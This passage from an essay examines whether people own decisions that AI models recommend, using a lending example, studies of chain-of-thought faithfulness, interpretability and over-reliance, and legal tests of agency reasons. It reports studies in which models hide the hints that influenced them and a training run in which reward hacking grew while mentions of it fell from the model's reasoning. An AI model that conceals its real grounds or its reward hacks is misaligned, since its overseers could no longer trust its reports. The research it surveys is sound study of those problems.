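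All three may read well, but that is weak evidence that they are faithful. Wang suggests a comparison for language models that explain people's decisions, and it also suits a model's account of itself. The lender could give the application and the word "refuse" to a second model that had no part in the recommendation, and ask it to explain the refusal. If its explanation is just as convincing, then how convincing the first model's explanation is tells the lender nothing about whether it is faithful. The second explanation could be as convincing because anyone who saw only the application would probably mention the debt and the short job history.

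### Planting a hint

Researchers can seldom compare a model's account with the truth, because they don't know what the output depended on. So they add a possible influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it. A lender could do the same by submitting an application twice with different addresses. If the recommendation changed, the explanation should mention the address.

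Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic used this design in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an earlier answer, and information the model was not supposed to have. Young (2026) reports their results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an officer should not take length as a sign of candour. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

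Those two models date from early 2025. Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

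Even if a lender chose a model with a score as good as 89.9%, the reasoning would omit the influence in about one influenced answer in ten. Rudin thinks that at this error rate nobody can trust any of the explanations. The scores are also imprecise. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about a professor's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance.

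The test also covers only the hints that the researcher planted. A model's explanation can mention all of them and still leave out another influence on its answer that nobody thought to vary.

### The reasoning and the answer

Many users see only a model's final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines whether a hint that appears in the model's reasoning also appears in the answer. Young searched the reasoning and the answer for words such as "professor" or "leaked" in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

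| Where words about the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score for its reasoning, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was the most open about the hint, mentioning it only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases.

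These percentages are rough, because a keyword such as "source" or "pattern" can appear in a text that doesn't acknowledge any influence, and a model might have given the wrong answer even without the hint. The gap between the two texts is still too wide for a lender to ignore. If the officer sees only the recommendation and a paragraph of reasons, she may miss a postcode that the reasoning discusses openly. The lender could show her the reasoning too, but it typically runs to thousands of words or word fragments, and she may have fifty files to review.

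Young's data partly support the idea that models leave out whatever looks bad. Of the cases involving a professor, 58.8% mentioned the hint in both texts, whereas 62.7% of those involving illicit information mentioned it only in the reasoning. But Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If lending is similar, a model's account would probably omit the influence of a postcode that helps to predict default.

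### Training pressure on the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google looked for this effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on the content of that reasoning, and measured it by the shortcuts the model took without mentioning them. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work.

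Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

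This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released. But a lender could apply similar pressure. A compliance department that disliked seeing postcodes in a model's reasoning might penalise the model for mentioning them. The reasoning would then look better, though the model might still refuse the same applicants.

Models also differ in how much they can control what their reasoning contains. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, and nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark that measures this control did not yet exist. The more control a model has, the less an officer can infer when its reasoning doesn't mention a postcode.

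### When a model needs to write things down

Written reasoning deserves more trust when the model can't do the task without it, because models struggle to disguise reasoning they need. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind that support this. In one, a model had to solve a hard science problem while making its reasoning appear to concern a different subject, and a second model tried to detect the real subject.

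Researchers can test whether a model's answer on a task depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them and checked whether the answer changed. If it did not, the answer depended little on the missing or corrupted steps. Lanham and colleagues found that the answer's dependence on the text varied substantially from task to task.

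Applying F would be easy for a language model, which can combine three yes/no facts without writing anything. Its written reasoning could therefore omit the postcode without changing the refusal. Adding up a year of repayments from bank statements is harder, and the model may need to write out the intermediate sums. The officer therefore has better grounds for trusting the model's account of how it calculated a debt figure than its account of why that figure led to a refusal, but she needs the account of the refusal to own the decision.

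Reasoning that does produce the answer can still be incomplete. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that accumulates over many sentences. It investigates this by restarting the model from different points in the reasoning and comparing the resulting answers. In lending, an applicant's postcode might lead the model to write at length about their debts. Everything it wrote about the debts could be true, and those sentences could have led to the refusal. Yet someone from another area with the same debts would have got the loan, because the model would have written little about them. An officer could agree with every line of the reasoning without learning that the debts alone would not have led to a refusal.

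*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on naturally worded prompts without planted hints. Models sometimes had a systematic bias that their reasoning never mentioned, or used a plainly illogical step to simplify a problem. Reasoning models did better than other models but still had these faults.

### Training a model to report its weights

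Developers might also train models to describe their own decisions more accurately. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tried this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), with a design much like the one Morris and colleagues used on people choosing rental homes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between flats, loans, holidays and so on according to randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet surroundings. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights, but the models reported the weights fairly accurately when asked. Further training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate, even for decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make.

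This result is some of the best evidence that a model's account of itself can contain more than a guess at what would sound reasonable. The weights were random, so the model could not have inferred them from common sense. The result also avoids the weakness of the hint tests because it concerns how much every listed attribute counted, not whether the model mentioned one of them.

Besides the weights, the officer may also need to know the cut-off, the score at which the model refuses an applicant. Suppose the lender's model reports that it gives a short job history 1 point, high debt 1 point and a listed postcode 2 points. With a cut-off of 2 points, it makes exactly the same decisions as F, and a short job history and high debt are together enough for a refusal. With a cut-off of 3 points, it makes the same decisions as H, and only people who live in a listed postcode can be refused. The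 question of a cut-off did not arise in the experiment because the models were choosing between two options. The officer would also need some assurance that the training had worked for loan decisions, which she could get only by testing the model's reports against what it did.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the activation values inside a model instead of what it writes. Individual units often have no clear role. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns spread over many units that correspond to something in the input, such as a curve in a picture or a positive tone in a sentence. To test whether the model uses a feature, they can remove it, strengthen it, or replace it with activations copied from a run on a different input, and then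 see how the output changes. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour.

Suppose a researcher found a feature that was active for listed postcodes and suppressed it while the model processed the applicant with all three facts. The model would still refuse her because of her debt and job history. An intervention inside the model can therefore miss a sufficient ground for the same reason that editing her address did. To detect it, the researcher would have to suppress features in combination.

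The best-known comparison between a model's internal workings and its own account of them comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computed the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

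The explanation is wrong about the steps but right about the grounds, since the answer depended on 36 and 59 whichever method the model used. A loan officer could tolerate that kind of mistake, but she should worry about where the explanation probably came from. The model's training data contain many descriptions of how people add, and the model seems to have reproduced one, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own choices by citing plausible causes. Its explanation of a loan refusal could similarly come from descriptions of how loan officers refuse people, and would be unlikely to mention a list of postcodes.

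### How much the traces cover

Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did most of the tracing on a substitute network, built from more readable parts to imitate the original, and then checked the results by intervening on the original. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and a loan application with its supporting documents is far longer.

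Coverage is worse for agents. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it navigated live websites. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it tried to use something that was not on the page, such as a nonexistent search box. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one error and one valid action, the classifier could pick out the error about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along the classifier's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions.

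That is good control but only a partial explanation. The direction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. When the researchers tried to locate the components responsible, their best intervention corrected only 8.9% of the errors. The information the model relied on also varied from case to case. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before. If the researchers corrupted the list of available actions in these steps, the model recovered the element from the record of its earlier actions, so either source was enough to produce the output, as with the applicant's refusal.

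There may also be no single correct trace to find. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues and by Sutter and colleagues suggesting that the same behaviour can have several valid mechanistic explanations. Williams and colleagues discuss a related finding called feature splitting, in which the same method divides a network into fewer, broader features or into more, finer ones, depending on the researcher's settings. They doubt that one division must be the true one. They think interpretability researchers should pick the division that suits their purpose, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is real.

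This is only a limited problem for ownership, because two circuits that process the postcode differently can both imply that the same facts were enough for a refusal, just as two formulas for F can. The officer has a problem only if the competing explanations differ on which facts were enough, and then someone can settle the matter by changing the facts and running the model again.

The officer has more reason to worry about the labels. A researcher may call a feature "listed postcode" because it is active for listed postcodes, when it actually responds to signs of low income or to foreign surnames. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers have long argued about what makes a representation stand for one thing rather than another that usually accompanies it. The officer might accept low income as a reason for caution but would reject a surname, so a plausible but mistaken label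 could lead her to endorse a reason the model didn't use.

### Letting a solver decide

A developer can avoid much of this by not letting the language model make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into logical conditions and looks in the patient's record for evidence on each of them.
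2. Where the record has no evidence, a written policy may supply a value, which the system marks as an assumption.
3. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, works out whether the patient is eligible.
4. Another solver finds a smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision.
5. A language model turns the results into prose for the clinician.

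For comparison, VERDICT's developers tested ordinary language models that match patients to trials and give reasons. They edited patients' records so that a model's stated reasons for a rejection no longer applied, then ran the model again. Depending on the system, the decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who checked a sample of the edits judged about 80% of them valid. Where the edit was valid and the rejection remained, the stated reasons were either false or incomplete. In VERDICT, changing the facts from step 4 always reverses the decision, because the solver derives those facts and the decision from the same conditions. VERDICT was also no less accurate than the other systems. With GPT-4.1 on 552 pairs of patients and trials, it scored 0.900 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.884 for the best of the others.

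The guarantee covers only the steps after the language model has read the documents. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT's answers differed from the reference answers in 59 of 363 cases. The developers traced 10 of these to mistakes in translating the text into conditions and another 31 to how the system filled in missing information. The patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so a hospital might see more errors of both kinds.

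In a similar system for loans, a language model might have to decide whether a year of temporary contracts counts as a short job history. It might tend to count the contracts that way only for applicants in listed postcodes. The solver would then correctly derive a refusal from high debt and a short job history, and the postcode would not appear in the derivation. The officer could still look up the contracts, because VERDICT links each condition to its evidence. If she agreed that they amounted to a short job history, she would be refusing the applicant on grounds she had judged for herself. But she would not find out that the system treats people with the same contracts differently unless she compared applicants.

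The solver's derivation can also be incomplete. If the lender had written F into the system, the solver could prove that the applicant with all three facts fails its conditions by citing only her debt and job history. The facts from step 4 would reveal that her postcode also matters, because every change that would get her the loan includes a different address. Better still, the lender could have the solver list every set of facts that is enough for a refusal, since the solver has the whole rule.

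### Five accounts and the four tests

| Account | Accurate | Complete | Assessable | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given with or after the answer | Unreliable | No | Yes | If the officer sees them before signing |
| Reasoning written before the answer | More so if the task requires it | Not reliably | Yes, if she has time to read it | Yes |
| Trained reports of weights | Fairly, in early tests | Only with the cut-off, and if weights describe the rule | Yes | Yes |
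| Circuit tracing | For the parts it covers | No | Only if the labels are right | Rarely |
| A solver's derivation | Yes, given the facts it received | If it lists every sufficient ground | Yes | Yes |

Circuit tracing does badly on timing because it takes hours, but a lender could use it in an audit before the officer handles any applications. A feature for listed postcodes would be worth finding even if nobody could say how it affected a particular refusal. The solver does best because its rule is readable as built, so it is hardly a post-hoc explanation. Only the reading of the documents remains opaque.

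A lender that keeps an ordinary language model can still make the model's written reasons more useful by attaching something the loan officer can check. Lumbroso cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People were better at telling the two apart when they could consult a source or notice an inconsistency in the explanation. The lender could, for example, attach the page of the bank statement that shows the debt. The officer could then check whether the debt is real, but not whether it affected the model's recommendation.

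## Deciding on reasons of one's own

An officer who has found the debt on a bank statement may not care whether it affected the model's recommendation. She sees that the applicant owes a lot and has only just started work, thinks this is enough to refuse the loan, and refuses it. The second premise of the argument from reconstruction applies only if she adopts an output because the model gave it. If she has sufficient reasons of her own, the refusal may not rest on the model's grounds, and she doesn't need to find out what they were.

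### Justification in place of explanation

*Justifiability and AI*, by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu, supports part of this reply by arguing that someone who loses out from an algorithm's decision needs a justification more than an account of what caused it. People often trust things they don't understand. Patients have taken paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the institutions that test and approve drugs. Understanding a system can also make people trust it less. The paper's example is an imagined system for allocating donated organs that is simple and otherwise fair, but lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

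In another of the paper's examples, Tom is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 places have gone to white patients in poor health, aged 51 to 60, and the rest, including Tom's, to black patients in good health, aged 21 to 30. To justify his place, someone would have to consider how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how many years of life it would add, and whether race played any part. Babic and his co-authors doubt that anyone could justify this queue, unless perhaps a random draw had produced it. They think people should do this moral reasoning themselves rather than automate it.

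Babic and his co-authors also accept justifications that come after the decision. An appeal judge in an American federal court usually takes the facts as the trial court found them and considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. Even if the trial judge is a former prosecutor who favours the police, the appeal judge does not try to work out what actually motivated her. Babic and his co-authors allow exceptions, such as evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

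This account of when a decision should stand is plausible, but, for the reason Davidson gave, it does not settle whose decision it was. The paper quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that when "we act for that reason, it becomes our motivating reason". The officer can make a justifying reason her own in this way only by acting on it, which she can no longer do once she has signed.

### Giving the model another job

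An employer can also arrange the work so that people have to find their own reasons. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that people must be able to explain the final decision, even if they can't explain the model. Buijsman advises against systems whose output has much the same content as the decision. F is a clear example, since "refuse" on the officer's screen becomes "refuse" in the applicant's letter. Buijsman prefers arrangements like these:

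- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it.
- In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each case independently, and either could send the patient for more tests.
- A health insurer automatically pays claims that a system scores highly enough. Employees assess the rest without any help from AI.

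A doctor using the sepsis system can explain her diagnosis without mentioning the AI, by citing test results she knows how to read. An employee who rejects an insurance claim can also leave out the AI and say what was wrong with the claim.

A lender could copy the insurer by approving everyone whom F would approve and sending everyone else to an officer who has never heard of F. Suppose she refuses only people with both a short job history and high debt. F would approve none of those people, so they all reach her, and the lender refuses exactly them. A listed postcode delays some other applicants but doesn't cause anyone to be refused.

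The same arrangement works less well with H, which refuses only people who have a listed postcode and either a short job history or high debt. H approves an applicant with a short job history and high debt if she lives elsewhere, so the officer never sees her. The officer sees the applicant who also has a listed postcode and refuses her because of her debt and job history, and that refusal is the officer's own. But the lender has treated two people with the same debts and job histories differently because of where they live, and the officer has no way of knowing this.

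### The output-swap test

Most officers will see the output along with the application. Suppose an officer reads "refuse", looks through the file, finds the high debt and short job history, and records them as her reasons. Both facts are true, and she sincerely thinks they justify a refusal. But they may not be why she refused, because someone who already has a result can usually find something to support it, as people did in the choice blindness experiments.

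A useful test is whether she would have decided differently if the output had changed but her reasons had stayed the same. Suppose the model had returned "grant" for this application, and she would then have granted the loan, noting that plenty of people who have just started work have debts. In that case, the output determined her decision, rather than the debt and job history, so the second premise applies to her after all.

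A second test is to keep the output the same and change the reasons. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's technical infrastructure, citing a lack of money. The organisation does lack money, but the manager is worried about how the changes would affect his own role and would reject the proposal even if money became available. The table shows how the two tests together distinguish an officer who follows the model from one who judges the application.

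| Output | High debt and short job history | Officer who follows the model | Officer who judges the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | yes | refuses | refuses |
| grant | yes | grants | refuses |
| refuse | no | refuses | grants |
| grant | no | grants | grants |

For the applicant to whom all three facts apply, the two officers make the same decision and may write the same explanation. They would decide differently only in cases that did not arise.

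Many officers are somewhere in between. If an application is borderline, it can be reasonable to let a model with a good record settle it. An officer who does this fails the output-swap test, because her own reasons were not enough to decide the case. They still contributed to the decision, so if Zeiser is right that ownership comes in degrees, the officer partly owns the refusal.

An output can also lead her to a reason she would otherwise have missed. Suppose the model returns "refuse", which surprises her, so she rereads the file and notices that the payslips look altered. If the model had returned "grant", she would have missed this and granted the loan. But the test holds her reasons fixed, and now that she has noticed the problem with the payslips, she would refuse the loan whatever the model returned, so she passes the test.

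Failing the output-swap test does not prove that a decision belongs to the model. Suppose an officer reads the application, decides to refuse it because of the debt, then sees that the model has also returned "refuse" and signs. If the model had returned "grant", she would have doubted herself and granted the loan. The model is like Black in Frankfurt's example, who never needed to intervene. The officer refused the loan for her own reason, and it seems wrong to deny that the decision was hers because of what she would have done otherwise. Passing the test does not prove that a decision is the officer's own, either. An officer who refuses everyone always passes it, but she would fail the test that removes the debt, because she would still refuse.

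The officer can't reliably run the test on herself, because she would have to guess what she would have done if the output had been different. The lender can run it on a group of officers using old applications. For each file, half the officers see "refuse" attached and the other half see "grant". If officers turn down many more applicants when they see "refuse", the output is settling many of their decisions, though the lender will not know which ones.

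### Judging first and consulting the model second

If the officer records her decision before she sees the output, the output can't have shaped her reasons. Hatherley and colleagues recommend such measures, which are known as cognitive forcing. Another example is making users wait thirty seconds for a recommendation.

Some evidence suggests that the order matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and ordinary user reviews before rating their attitude to a product and their intention to buy it. The AI summary influenced them more when they saw it before the reviews, but the reviews influenced them equally in either position. The experiment varied the order of the evidence, which is not quite the same as asking people to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI summary.

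People who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation still move towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first independently and then with an AI's recommendation. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The pathologists moved towards the AI's figure whether this made their estimates better or worse. An officer with fifty files a day would probably also move towards the AI's recommendation, but her first decision would at least be on record.

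Judging first can also make people too attached to their own answers. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answers. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They were right in 53.9% of cases, while a control group without the system was right in 55.5%. Most of their answers were probably their own, but were little more accurate than random guesses.

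Doctors in a more realistic trial did better. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who first worked alone scored 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but doctors who used the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

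In the trial, doctors who first worked alone then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts unexpectedly suggested that it often echoed them. A lender that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run its model before anyone enters the officer's decision.

Recording both decisions is most useful when they differ, because the lender can then ask the officer why she changed her mind. She may name a fact she had missed, such as a second loan, and a new decision based on that fact can be her own. If she can say only that the model disagreed, she is relying on its track record, as Bob relied on the track record of his cancer software.

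### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues claim that post-hoc explanations can give doctors a functional understanding of a model, make doctors more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. They do not claim that explanations solve the whole problem of opacity, and they reject the assumption that opacity is a single problem with a single solution.

They use "functional understanding" to mean, roughly, the ability to predict how a model's output would change if its input did. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved this ability. Buijsman cites the same experiment among several in which explanations did little to improve how people relied on a model or how well they performed overall. Both may be right, since a person can get better at predicting a model's output without making better decisions.

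Being able to predict the model matters more for ownership. An officer who knew how F would respond to every change in an application would know all its grounds. But her predictions would have to be very accurate, because an officer who relied on the two-out-of-three rule would usually predict F correctly and still be wrong about its grounds.

As for justification, Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining post-hoc explanations with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call institutional explanations, which cover matters such as why the developers should be trusted and what they did to avoid bias. A doctor who has this information can defend her decision to use the system, but she learns little from it about why the system reached its conclusion about a particular patient. It therefore supports her ownership of the decision to use the system more than her ownership of the diagnosis.

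### What explanations do for accuracy

Their main evidence on accuracy is an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which 113 radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All of them saw an AI score for each image, and a random half also saw a heat map. The paper also reports a similar experiment at a Siemens factory, where 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects.

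Other studies have found smaller benefits or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's output alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

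*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 457 American clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased to make systematic errors.

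The studies measured accuracy in different ways, so the percentages below are comparable only within a row.

| Task | No AI | AI output | AI output with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | not tested | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lung lesions | not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | no significant change |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% (not a significant gain) |
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
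| Respiratory failure, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% (not a significant gain) |

Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner and colleagues' conclusion that people with heat maps were more likely to follow correct outputs and more likely to overrule wrong ones. This was true of the factory workers, who overruled 96.9% of wrong outputs with the maps and 86.4% without them. The maps also made the radiologists follow correct outputs more often (82.1% of the time instead of 72.4%), but the radiologists overruled only 50.8% of wrong outputs with the maps, compared with 57.7% without them. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for that difference, so it may be due to chance. Even so, the radiologists' gain seems to have come from trusting the AI more, which helped only because the AI was usually right.

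For the factory workers, a map highlighted the part of the board that looked abnormal, and a worker could look there and see that a component was missing. She would then have her own reason to reject the board, whatever score the AI had given it. The map only had to point her to the right place, which it could do without faithfully representing how the model had calculated the score.

Some of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The explanation could therefore reveal an irrelevant reason in time for clinicians to act and still not help them, because they had to realise that a highlighted bone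 meant the model was responding to age. Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of lost accuracy, with a margin of error from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, so a modest benefit remains possible.

This experiment is also close to an output-swap test on a group. The clinicians had the symptoms, test results and X-rays. If they had decided on that evidence alone, the biased predictions would have made no difference. But their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, so the output must have determined many diagnoses for which they could have cited clinical evidence.

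### When people stop checking

People tend to defer to a model even when they have reasons not to. Buijsman describes a financial game in which Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed advice because it came from an AI, even when it contradicted both the information available to them and their own assessment. People also don't adjust much for a model's accuracy. Yin and colleagues found that participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

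Experience on the job does not prevent this. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time on the task and clicked less. They had apparently stopped looking for reasons of their own. If a lender improves its model, its officers may therefore own fewer of their decisions.

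Explanations do not reliably make people less likely to accept automated advice. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Mor Vered and colleagues in which explanations failed to reduce this tendency and in some cases increased it. Explanations may not even need to contain any information to gain people's trust. Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some people placebo explanations, which offered no insight into a recommendation, and found that they reported about as much trust in the system as people given real ones.

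Explanations have had more encouraging results when they make an answer easier to check. Buijsman cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by de Jong and colleagues, in which explanations designed to do this reduced over-reliance and improved performance. In a study by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. An explanation of a puzzle's solution shows why the answer is right, and can do so even if the chatbot reached it another way. A person who follows the explanation then has her own reason for accepting the answer, as the factory worker did.

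### Trust and felt responsibility

Explanations may affect trust more than accuracy. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

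These participants were in the position of the decision subject, so we cannot infer from their trust whether the judge had made the ruling her own. They also could not check the explanations. If placebo explanations can raise trust as much as real ones, a false account of an AI-assisted ruling might discourage appeals as effectively as a true one, including well-founded ones.

Explanations might also change whom people blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that a system that seems to give reasons for its decisions may look like an agent that deserves blame for them, which would obscure its developers' responsibility. They cite evidence that people already blame AI systems for harm, but it does not show that explanations increase this blame. If explanations do increase it, an officer who reads "the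 model's reasons" every day may also come to feel that the refusals are the model's.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, measured how responsible people felt, which is closer to ownership. In their experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, each with six possible actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six available or disabled those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. The last emergency always ended in a crash, after which participants rated how responsible they felt.

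People with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also thought they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Their decisions in the earlier emergencies were more accurate, but cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as people keep a meaningful choice.

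Feeling responsible for a decision is still an uncertain sign of owning it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, although the AI had already ruled out four actions for them. Likewise, a loan officer who can sign or override the model's decision may feel fully responsible for refusing a loan, even if she would have approved it had the model returned "grant". Responsibility for a crash is also partly a matter of blame, which is distinct from ownership.

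A more direct measure would compare what people decide with what they think ought to count. Researchers could ask loan officers to write down which facts justify a refusal, then some weeks later give them applications with the AI's outputs swapped at random. An officer who owned her decisions would keep to her standards when the output changed, or could point to something in the file that made her revise them. Researchers could then give half of the officers explanations, some faithful and some not, and see whether the faithful ones brought decisions closer to the officers' standards. Decisions could move closer to those standards without becoming more accurate, because the standards might be poor.

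## How law tests whether an official decided

Researchers can show many officers the same old file with different model outputs, but a court reviewing a refusal has only one officer, who has already decided. Judges faced this problem long before officials used computers, and have developed several tests of whether an official really made the decision she signed. Most of these tests bind public bodies and courts, not private lenders, so suppose the loan officer now works for a government loan scheme.

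### The reasons an agency acted on

The best-known American test comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. Under the final plan, other people's preferred shares would become shares in the new company, but the Commission insisted that the managers give theirs up for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It ruled against them because it believed that courts already barred managers from making such purchases, although it found no dishonesty or unfair price.

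The Supreme Court held that courts did no such thing. The Commission's lawyers then offered the better argument that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the Commission's long experience justified a strict rule. The Court agreed that the Commission could have made a rule on that basis, but the Commission had not done so, and the Court judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". Davidson later made the same point about individuals.

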